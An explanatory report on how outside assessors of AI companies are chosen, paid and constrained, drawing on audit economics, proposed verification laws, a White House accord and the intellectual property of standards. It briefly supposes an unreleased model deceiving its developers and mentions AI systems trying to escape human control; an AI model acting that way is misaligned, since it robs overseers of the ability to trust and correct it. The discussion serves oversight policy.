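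| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Can the assessor disclose that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full text, but not the public. A reader could easily take a favorable report on the released models as reassurance about all of them.

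OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

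Anthropic's arrangement clearly gives more access, but the difference in what can be published is smaller than it looks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report pointed out.

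A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the November redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because it could help other developers speed up. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. The report's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Anthropic broadly agrees, but its agreement with the assessor does not replace the evidence outsiders would need to check the finding.

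The secrecy would matter less if assessors had a settled procedure to follow. Investors can accept a financial audit without seeing the working papers, partly because auditors must follow established rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no established methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Outside researchers need to see how an assessor reached a conclusion to find the mistakes in it.

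Anthropic's worry about competitors is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to let only METR see the redacted evidence. Although White's letter doesn't propose it, a second assessor could examine that evidence under the same duty of confidentiality and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

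## Does competition between assessors and schemes weaken the standard?

A second assessor adds little if the company can choose one it expects to agree with the first. Most AI companies choose and pay their own assessors, under both federated and proprietary standards, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose the next job to a more lenient rival.

An assessor can usually be lenient without lying, for example by sampling thirty records where a stricter one would sample a hundred, accepting a policy document in place of a test, or leaving the riskiest product out of the report. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. A narrow audit is also cheaper, so careful firms lose on price as well. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the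 White House accord, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from this kind of competition.

### One owner or many certifiers

A standard's sole owner has a reason to be strict that a competing certifier lacks. AIUC would lose its main product if buyers stopped trusting AIUC-1. A lenient ISO/IEC 42001 certifier keeps the whole fee for each certificate it issues, but shares the loss of business with every other certifier if buyers stop trusting the standard.

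Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a certifier could earn a fee *f* by passing a client that ought to fail. With probability *q* the mistake comes to light, and everyone who issues that certificate loses future business worth *L* in total, of which this certifier's share is *s*. Leniency then pays if

*f* > *q* × *s* × *L*

Suppose the fee is $20,000, the chance of discovery is 10% and the total loss is $1 million. A sole owner bears all of the loss, so it expects to lose $100,000 and should refuse to pass the client. If twenty certifiers share the loss equally, the one that passes the client expects to lose only $5,000, so it gains by doing so.

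Accreditation can correct this by penalizing only the lenient certifier. In the example, losing accreditation would have to cost the certifier more than $150,000. A federated standard can therefore be as strict as a proprietary one, but only if the accreditation body finds lenient certifiers and is willing to suspend them.

The sole owner's strictness also depends on how often undeserved passes are discovered. If only one in a hundred is, the owner's expected loss falls to $10,000 and leniency becomes profitable for the owner too. Discovery may well be rare in AI, because a bank whose certified agent leaks customer records can't easily tell whether the testing was lax or the attack was new.

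A standard's owner may also have rivals. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more favourable to the companies they rated and worse at predicting defaults. This happened even though both agencies had famous names to protect and many of their readers were professional investors. If several private marks for AI agents compete for the same vendors, their owners will face similar pressure.

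Competition can have the same effect among assessors who apply a common standard. For *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state restricted what garages could charge, which left them to attract customers in other ways. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competitors weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't rule out every other explanation, but the risk of losing customers may explain why these garages passed more cars. Unlike a driver, an AI vendor has to show its certificate to buyers, who may learn which assessors are strict, but the history of credit ratings suggests that this will help less than one might hope.

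### What happened when Gujarat changed the terms

The best evidence on how to pay assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator set the limits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random between the existing system and a new one with four changes:

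- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust they emit, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants themselves polluted less. The same auditors also reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement came from the new terms and not from hiring more honest people.

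Gujarat's old system was close to a federated standard. The regulator approved many private firms, which applied public criteria and still produced false reports. This suggests that common criteria and an official list of assessors are not enough. The four changes were made together, so a scheme that copies only the random assignment can't count on the full effect.

The finding about choice and payment applies well to AI, because vendors hire assessors on much the same terms as the plants did. Repeat measurements would also work for narrow claims. If an assessor reports that an agent refused all 5,000 unauthorised refunds, another tester can rerun a random 100 of the scenarios on the same version.

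Broader claims are harder to recheck. The researchers could show that auditors had lied because particulates have a measurable concentration and a legal limit. There is no comparable measure of whether a developer's safeguards against deception are adequate, so when two evaluators disagree, neither can prove that the other was lenient. Random assignment also needs many assessors who can do the same job. Plenty of firms can review the logs of a customer-support agent, but very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models.

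### TRUSTe and the value of a mark

TRUSTe, founded in 1997, licensed a privacy seal to websites that met its criteria. It owned the seal, reviewed the websites and charged them, so the reasons defenders of proprietary schemes give for an owner to be strict all applied to it.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites certified by TRUSTe with several hundred thousand other popular sites. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, but only 2.5% of the uncertified ones. Most certified sites were fine, but visitors would have been wrong to take the seal as a sign that a site was safer than others.

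Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. Well-known shops don't need a seal to reassure their customers, so if a seal is easy to get, the dubious sites that gain a lot from it have the most reason to apply. The Better Business Bureau's rival privacy seal did not show the same pattern, so the problem was not inherent in selling seals.

The comparison is imperfect because TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software. A site could have met TRUSTe's criteria and still got a bad rating from SiteAdvisor, so some of the gap may reflect weak criteria rather than lax reviews.

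The Federal Trade Commission's case against TRUSTe, settled in November 2014, is clearer evidence about the reviews. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but the Commission said TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let some clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000. TRUSTe said the missed checks were under a tenth of the total, which is some defence, but they went on for about seven years without buyers noticing.

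TRUSTe shows that a valuable mark isn't enough to keep its owner diligent when customers can't see whether the owner has done the work. But one bad scheme doesn't prove that owners generally neglect their marks. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, has kept manufacturers' and retailers' confidence for more than a century.

How far this applies to AI depends on the buyer. A bank's security team can ask for the full AIUC-1 report, while few website visitors would ask for the details behind a privacy seal. Adverse selection could still occur, because a start-up with an unfamiliar agent gains more from a trustmark than Google would. The easiest lesson to apply is to make missed checks visible. AIUC promises quarterly tests and could publish the date of the latest one for each certificate. If AIUC skipped promised tests, the Commission could bring a case against it like the one against TRUSTe.

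### Who should license the assessors?

If neither competition nor a valuable mark guarantees strictness, governments could decide which assessors to recognise. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to do this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would monitor their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

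This division suits harms that happen often enough to count. If the target were a maximum rate of wrongful rejections by hiring software, a government could compare the rates among two private regulators' clients after a year. It couldn't do the same for the risk that an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both have perfect records until a disaster. For that risk, the government would need to examine the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

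*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball would certify whole companies instead of single models, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. He prefers competing certifiers to one regulator because nobody yet knows which approach works, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that turned a version of the idea into model legislation.

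Legal protection makes certification more attractive, but it weakens the argument that reputation will keep certifiers strict. TRUSTe's seal was worth buying only as long as website visitors trusted it, whereas a certificate that blocks lawsuits is valuable even if no customer trusts it. A lenient certifier could therefore lose its reputation and keep its clients. Voluntary participation also brings back adverse selection, because developers who expect the most lawsuits have the most to gain. A legislature could counter both problems by ending protection for all of a certifier's clients if it loses its authorisation. Developers would then have good reason to avoid a certifier that looked lax.

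Several American bills use versions of this model, and call the private bodies independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers gives the position of the main ones:

| Proposal | Who approves the verifiers | What it means for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House of Representatives | Verifiers need a licence and report to federal overseers | The largest developers must hire one | Introduced in July 2026 |
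| SB 813, California | The state attorney general | Certified developers get a shield from tort liability | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's AI law | The state consumer-protection department, up to five | Certification helps in court but is not a complete shield | Enacted in spring 2026, as a pilot lasting several years |

California therefore has SB 53, its 2025 transparency law for the largest developers, but does not license verifiers. Supporters of SB 813 may well try again. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom objects that transparency laws like California's leave companies "grading their own homework".

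The bills also differ in what a verifier would judge. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, auditors under a recent Illinois law check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company can pass by promising very little. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act went further and had verifiers judge whether the framework was adequate for catastrophic risks, but they could only recommend changes, which the draft did not require companies to adopt.

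Separating the tester from the builder does little good if the builder can replace the tester. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that independent verification earns trust because "the builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities". Gujarat had the same separation, with the state setting pollution limits and private auditors measuring the plants' emissions, yet most of the plants that broke the particulate limit still got a clean report.

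### Making insurers choose

This is also the main objection in an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished. Under the proposals above, developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer could send in an assessor, charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it.

Under the insurance proposal, the company being assessed would neither choose the assessor nor pay it directly, which are two of the features of the Gujarat experiment. Compulsory insurance would also close a gap in AIUC-1, which lets certified vendors go uninsured.

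Insurers may also care about some harms that a developer would ignore. In an article on insurance and AI, LawAI gives the example of fire-resistant houses. Making one house safer protects the neighbours too, but its owner gets only part of the benefit and so spends too little. An insurer that covers most of the street gets much more of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have a reason to pay for research that made all their models safer, even if no single developer did.

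The case for relying on insurers is weaker in practice. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for or whether the controls they describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify clients' security, so they mostly priced the risk instead of reducing it. Compulsory cover would give insurers more power to demand access, but they would still lack the expertise to use it.

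Insurers also compete for clients, and a developer could choose the one that asks the fewest questions and charges the lowest premium. Unlike a lenient auditor, that insurer would eventually pay for its mistake, but possibly only after several profitable years. It also wouldn't pay for damage above the policy limit, which is the same gap as in AIUC's insurance.

Other reformers would still have developers fund assessors but make the funding harder to withdraw. The Council on Foreign Relations published a proposal to pair funding with access in multi-year agreements, so that a developer couldn't quietly end either one after a bad report. An assessor's income would then depend much less on its next conclusion. The proposal would also assign the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public interest.

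With charitable funding, the developer being assessed doesn't pay for the assessment, but donors may have interests too. When AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of the leading developers, launched in January, Fortune (2026) reported that its funders included AIUC. AIUC would probably sell more certificates if audits became normal. This conflict is milder than when a client pays for its own audit, because AIUC doesn't gain from a favourable verdict on any particular developer.

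### The White House accord

None of these safeguards is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models with internal controls, an internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

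The third layer matters most for competition between assessors, and the accord leaves it to the company. A signatory can choose its auditor, set the fee and agree on the scope, much as a plant in Gujarat could before the experiment. The plants had less freedom in one respect, because the state set the limits and decided who could audit them.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, and they are to publish a roadmap for technical safety controls by the same date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, when the companies also aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and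 no date is set for the auditors to finish.

The auditors will start work before their clients have to settle the standards for the controls under review. Each company will write its own standards, and one that sets a low minimum will get a good report more easily. Because the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, Anthropic and OpenAI could arguably name assessors who already work with them.

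The deadlines do have some value, because six of the largest AI companies will each have to name an auditor or visibly miss a date, and journalists can ask what access the auditor got. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord also leaves open the possibility that Congress will turn the measures into law.

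### A regulator of the companies' own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could fill some of the accord's gaps. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

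Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December they apparently hadn't launched it, and its enforcement powers were still unclear.

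The Standards Authority would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms, but it would lack FINRA's legal backing. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most changes to its rules, and it can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. An AI developer that disliked the Standards Authority's decisions could presumably leave.

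The chemical industry's experience suggests that this matters. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, at first without outside checks or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that the members were reducing their pollution more slowly. AI developers are fewer and more closely watched, so they may find it easier to hold one another to a code. They also have some reason to, because one company's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them.

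Letting the authority certify auditors would stop a member from hiring a firm with no relevant skills. It would also let the companies under assessment decide together who may assess them, and they could exclude an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. Rivals who make such decisions jointly may also face antitrust problems. Ball favors having a third party between developers partly because sharing information directly carries antitrust risk.

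Even so, the authority could adopt most of Gujarat's reforms without waiting for Congress. Members could pay into a common fund, from which the authority would pay auditors a fixed fee. The authority could also assign auditors to companies and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests. With so few qualified auditors, it might have to assign them in rotation rather than at random. A member would still help choose the list of auditors, but it could no longer dismiss an auditor that gave it a bad report.

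## What can the author of a standard legally own?

A new body, such as the developers' planned authority, could write its own criteria or borrow existing ones. Whether it would need permission depends on which parts it borrowed, because no single legal right covers a whole standard.

Suppose a consultant in Chicago publishes a scorecard for AI governance and calls it Halyard. It asks 40 questions, such as whether a named executive approves each high-risk system before launch, and describes five levels of performance for each. A formula turns the levels into a total score, and companies that score well may display a badge. The consultant also keeps a bank of 600 test cases that she has never published. A rival firm now wants to sell something similar. Under US law, its position is roughly this:

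| Part of the scorecard | Main protection | What the rival may do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions and levels | Copyright | Cover the same subjects in its own words |
| Formula and method of scoring | Usually none | Use them, even commercially |
| Unpublished test cases | Trade secret and copyright | Write its own tests of the same criteria |
| Name | Trademark | Refer to it truthfully |
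| Badge | Certification mark, and copyright in the artwork | Design a different badge |

### Words and methods

Copyright covers the text as soon as the consultant writes it down, although an American author generally has to register a work before suing over it. It doesn't cover the method the text describes. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in an 1879 case. Charles Selden had published a book about a new bookkeeping method, with blank forms that fitted the business of a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. A competitor named Baker sold account books that did much the same with different columns and headings.

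In *Baker v. Selden*, Bradley held for the Court that anyone could use Selden's system and draw up the forms it required. The copyright only stopped others from publishing his explanation. Inventors have to satisfy the Patent Office that their methods are new, but authors get copyright without any such check. Bradley wrote that letting a book give its author a monopoly on a method would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

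Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (*Subject matter of copyright* in the U.S. Code), which denies protection to any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation. The U.S. Copyright Office's public circular *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* also lists formulas, algorithms and business procedures as unprotected.

The rival can therefore use Halyard's formula. If *x*₁ is the level, from 1 to 5, that a company reaches on the first question and *w*₁ is that question's weight, the score is

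*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀

With every weight at 0.5, a company at the top level throughout scores 100. Whether the consultant can own the choice of weights is less clear, because that choice reflects the consultant's judgement. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York protected a publisher's estimates of used-car prices partly because they reflected the publisher's judgement. The rival would answer that nobody can use the scoring method without its weights, which seems the stronger argument after *Baker*.

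The questions have better protection, but some leave little room for original wording. There are only a few natural ways to ask whether a company keeps a list of its AI systems, and courts won't protect words that are practically inseparable from an idea, a rule lawyers call merger. A paragraph that describes level four, with examples of good and bad evidence, involves many more choices, so the rival would be unwise to copy or closely paraphrase it.

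The rival can also use Halyard as it stands. It could buy a copy, assess a client against the 40 questions and charge for the work. But it would need permission to reprint the questions in its own handbook or build them into software it sells.

### Codes and classifications

American courts have had more trouble with numbers, short headings and categories. The American Dental Association publishes a code that gives every dental procedure a number, a short description and a long one. Delta Dental, an association of dental insurers, published its own version, which used most of the same numbers and short descriptions. The trial judge ruled that nobody could copyright a classification of a field of knowledge, and added that a committee's work could hardly be original.

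In *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental Plans Association*, Easterbrook (1997) rejected both points for the federal appeals court in Chicago. Dentists could have grouped procedures by complexity, by tools or by part of the mouth, and could have described each one differently. "Blood is shed in the ADA's committees about which description is preferable," he wrote. He held that even the numbers were original. Each began with a zero, for instance, which left plenty of unused numbers for new procedures.

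Under Easterbrook's ruling, dentists may still record treatments with the code, and Delta may give them forms for entering it on their bills. But Delta may not publish the code or an adapted version of it. The dentists had objected especially to the adaptations, because a shared code is less useful when several versions circulate. Copyright can therefore give an author some control over changes to a standard, but only over changes to its text.

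Alito (2004), in *Southco, Inc. v. Kanebridge Corporation*, reached the opposite conclusion about part numbers. Southco made screws and other fasteners, and gave each a nine-digit number in which certain digits stood for features such as thread size, material and finish. Kanebridge sold cheaper equivalents and printed Southco's numbers beside its own so that customers could compare the products. Samuel Alito, then a judge on the appeals court in Philadelphia, reasoned that once Southco had set its numbering rules, each screw could have only one number, so assigning it took no creativity. He also likened part numbers to titles and short phrases, which the Copyright Office refuses to register.

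Alito considered the two rulings consistent, and they partly are, because the dentists had to decide which procedures belonged together, while a screw's length and material are facts. But Southco also had to choose which features to include in its part numbers and which digits to use for them. Easterbrook counted such choices as part of the dentists' original work, whereas Alito treated them as part of the numbering system, in which Southco claimed no copyright.

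Lawyers also disagree about what the dental ruling protects. In 2005 another appeals court, in a case about transmission parts, was unsure of the ruling's basis. The copyright scholar William Patry sympathised with the court, calling the holding "mushy" on whether it covered the numbers, the scheme behind them, the descriptions, or only all three in combination (Patry, 2005).

In *Questioning Copyrights in Standards* (2007), Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the Chicago court got the case wrong, because a coding scheme is a "system" that section 102(b) excludes from copyright. She is also concerned about the consequences. In 2003 ISO proposed to charge software developers for building its country, language and currency codes into their products. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, warned that such fees would fragment the web, and ISO shelved the plan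 without promising never to revive it. Samuelson's policy argument is strongest for codes like these, which are useful only if everybody writes the same thing. It is weaker for AI scorecards, because two scorecards can word their questions about the same risk differently and both still work.

For Halyard, the practical differences are fairly small. The rival can use a label such as "Q17, level 3" because it is mechanical. The consultant's copyright covers the full descriptions of the levels under either ruling. Protection is uncertain for the headings, their grouping and the short names of the levels. If the consultant sued in Chicago, a trial judge would have to follow Easterbrook, and a rival that had copied all three would be at some risk of losing. In Philadelphia, the rival would have a better chance of persuading the court that it had taken only a system and some short phrases.

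### Patents and trade secrets

As Bradley noted, an author who wants exclusive rights in a method needs a patent. The Supreme Court made such patents much harder to get in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice Corporation had patented a way to use a computer as a go-between to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade wouldn't pay. The Court struck the patents down using a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that amounts to more than carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer.

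Halyard's scoring almost certainly couldn't be patented. Rating a company on 40 questions and adding up the results is an abstract idea, and putting it on a website adds only an ordinary computer. A technical invention for testing AI might qualify, such as a better way to run encrypted tests on a model without exposing the tests or the model. The consultant would have to apply within a year of publishing the invention, or before publishing it in most of Europe.

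The 600 test cases are easier to protect if she keeps them secret. US law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An employee who took the test cases to the rival would be liable, and the rival probably would be too if it knew where they came from. Copyright also protects the wording of the tests. In 1986, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a coaching company from using questions copied from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

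Publication permanently ends a trade secret. Testing can end it too if a vendor keeps the prompts, so the consultant needs to get a confidentiality agreement beforehand or run the tests in an enclave. Even then, the rival may legally write similar tests independently or work out a secret from information it obtained lawfully.

Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect them less than the consultant might expect. Suppose she publishes each company's 40 levels and total score but hides the weights. Each company's results give the rival one equation with the same 40 unknowns. With 40 companies whose equations are independent, the rival can solve for every weight exactly. If the consultant rounds the totals, the rival needs results from more companies to estimate the weights closely.

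### The name and the badge

Trademark law protects signs that customers use to identify where a product or service comes from. "Halyard" would be a good mark for a scorecard because a halyard is a rope for hoisting a sail and has nothing to do with AI. "AI Governance Scorecard" would be a poor mark because competitors need those words to describe their own products, so the consultant could usually register such a phrase only after customers had come to associate it with her.

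A trademark can last as long as its owner uses and renews it, whereas copyright eventually expires. The trademark doesn't stop the rival from mentioning Halyard truthfully, for instance in a chart that shows which of the rival's questions cover the same topics as Halyard's. But the rival can't suggest that the consultant approves of its product.

The badge is different because other companies will use it. US law has a special category for this, the certification mark, which tells buyers that someone else's goods or services meet the mark owner's criteria. The applicant has to give the trademark office a copy of the criteria. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, anyone who is harmed by the registration can ask to have it cancelled if the owner breaks certain rules. For Halyard, they would work like this:

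- The consultant must control the use of the badge. If she let companies display it without checking their scores, she could lose the registration.
- She may not make or sell the products that carry it. If she launched her own AI agent, she couldn't certify it.
- She may not refuse a product that meets the criteria, or withdraw the badge while it still does. A company that competes with her friends has as much right to the badge as they do.
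- She may use the badge only to certify. She can't also make it the brand of her consulting business, though she may advertise the certification programme.

The duty to treat applicants equally benefits companies that want the badge, not other assessors. The consultant can remain the only assessor, or approve a few others and turn away the rest. A proprietary scheme can therefore make its text available to everyone and still control certification. The ban on selling certified products doesn't by itself stop her from advising a company for a fee and then certifying it, which accreditation rules would forbid.

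### What changes in Europe

European copyright law similarly distinguishes expression from ideas. In 2012 the EU's highest court held, in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, that copyright does not protect what a computer program does. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and schemes for doing business "as such" from patents, so the formula would be no easier to patent there than in the United States. European trade secret rules are also close to the American ones.

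In the EU, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can for 15 years stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if its arrangement shows no creativity. American law has no equivalent right, and a rival may copy plain facts however much they cost to collect. The Supreme Court decided this in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), where a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's white pages.

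The database right is unlikely to cover Halyard's 40 questions. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU court held that only money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. The right might cover a collection of governance documents and incident reports from 500 AI companies. But it belongs only to makers based in the EU, so the Chicago consultant would need a suitable European company to qualify.

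The EU's rules on certification marks are stricter in one respect, because the owner of a mark may not run a business that supplies goods or services of the kind it certifies. Under the American rule, the consultant could sell an AI agent as long as it didn't carry her badge, but if she owned an EU certification mark for AI agents, she couldn't sell one at all.

### Who is the author?

The consultant may not even own the wording. If she wrote Halyard as part of her job at a consulting firm, US law treats the firm as the author. If she wrote it on weekends, a court would ask whether it was the kind of work the firm employed her to do, whether she did it largely within her normal hours and place of work, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the firm. Her employment contract may also give the firm more rights than the law would.

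If a bank had instead hired her as an independent contractor to write the scorecard, she would normally own the copyright, even though the bank had paid for the work. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 1989, in a case about a sculptor and the charity that had commissioned a statue from him. The bank would probably have permission to use the scorecard but couldn't stop her from selling it to other banks. To own the copyright, the bank would need a written transfer signed by her.

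A contract can also make the client the legal author from the start, but only for nine kinds of commissioned work, including "a test" and "answer material for a test". The bank would have a better argument for the 600 test cases than for the formula, which has no copyright to transfer. Even for the test cases, though, Congress was surely thinking of exams for people.

Ownership is harder to settle when a committee writes the standard, because volunteers rarely expect a dispute. Suppose twelve people help with the second edition of Halyard, and one of them rewrites the eight questions on data. He may own his wording, or he and the consultant may be joint authors of the whole edition. In the US, each joint author can use the work and license it to others without the other's permission, as long as they share the profits and don't grant exclusive rights. If the volunteer is a joint author, the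 rival could therefore get a licence from him. A volunteer who only suggested topics would usually own nothing, because copyright doesn't protect ideas.

Delta Dental argued that it was a joint author of the dental code, with the right to publish it, because it had taken part in the groups that drafted the code. Easterbrook left that question to the trial court. The dentists therefore won a ruling that their code could be copyrighted, but the ruling did not settle whether they were its only owners.

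A contributor agreement prevents this. The volunteer either transfers the copyright in his contributions or keeps it and gives the consultant a broad licence to publish, change and relicense them. A transfer or an exclusive licence has to be in writing and signed by him. He should also confirm that he didn't copy the material and that his employer has no claim to it, because a volunteer from a bank may have written it during working hours. The European standards bodies have their experts transfer exploitation rights to them for similar reasons.

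Such an agreement settles who may publish the third edition and who may sue over copying. It can't give the consultant ownership of the method, and it gives the volunteers a say in the next edition only if its terms provide for one.

AI models raise a different problem, because US law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to make them the author of the output, at least with the tools then available. People still have copyright in what they write themselves, in their creative changes to the output, and in their creative selection and arrangement of it.

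If the consultant asked a model for 40 questions and published them unedited, the rival could probably copy every word. If she wrote them herself and used a model only to correct the grammar, she would still own the copyright. If she picked 40 questions from 300 that a model had generated and grouped them under her own headings, she might own the selection and arrangement but not the individual questions. The rival could then copy ten of them, but copying all 40 in the same order would risk infringement. The model's developer may have promised her any rights in the output, but that promise can't create a copyright.

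A standard's author should keep her drafts to show what she wrote herself, and she must disclose any substantial AI-generated text when she registers the work with the Copyright Office. Her trademark, badge and trade secrets don't depend on human authorship, so they will matter more as models write a larger share of such documents.

### AI Usage Classifications

AI Usage Classifications, an Australian scheme, shows how much an owner can claim. Its labels tell readers or customers how far AI contributed to a document, picture or product. The scheme's owner, AIUC Global, is not the company behind AIUC-1, and the labels are unrelated to testing AI agents. According to AIUC Global's *Our Journey*, founders Haim Ozchakir and Dunja Lewis started out with an interest in responsible procurement.

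AIUC Global's *Discover the AI Usage Classifications™ Standard* gives a one-sentence definition and some examples for each of its five labels: AI-Free, Human-Led, Co-Created, AI-Led and AI-Generated. For instance, a report that a team wrote and then spell-checked with AI is Human-Led, while a cover letter that AI drafted and the applicant lightly edited is AI-Led. The labels don't indicate whether the use of AI was good or ethical.

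Everyone who uses the badges needs a licence. It has been free for individuals since the start of 2026, according to AIUC Global's *AIUC Personal*, but organisations pay a subscription. Under AIUC Global's *License Undertaking* (2025), they pay twelve months in advance for a licence that they can't transfer and that AIUC Global can revoke. They must also cover AIUC Global's losses if someone brings a claim over their use of the marks.

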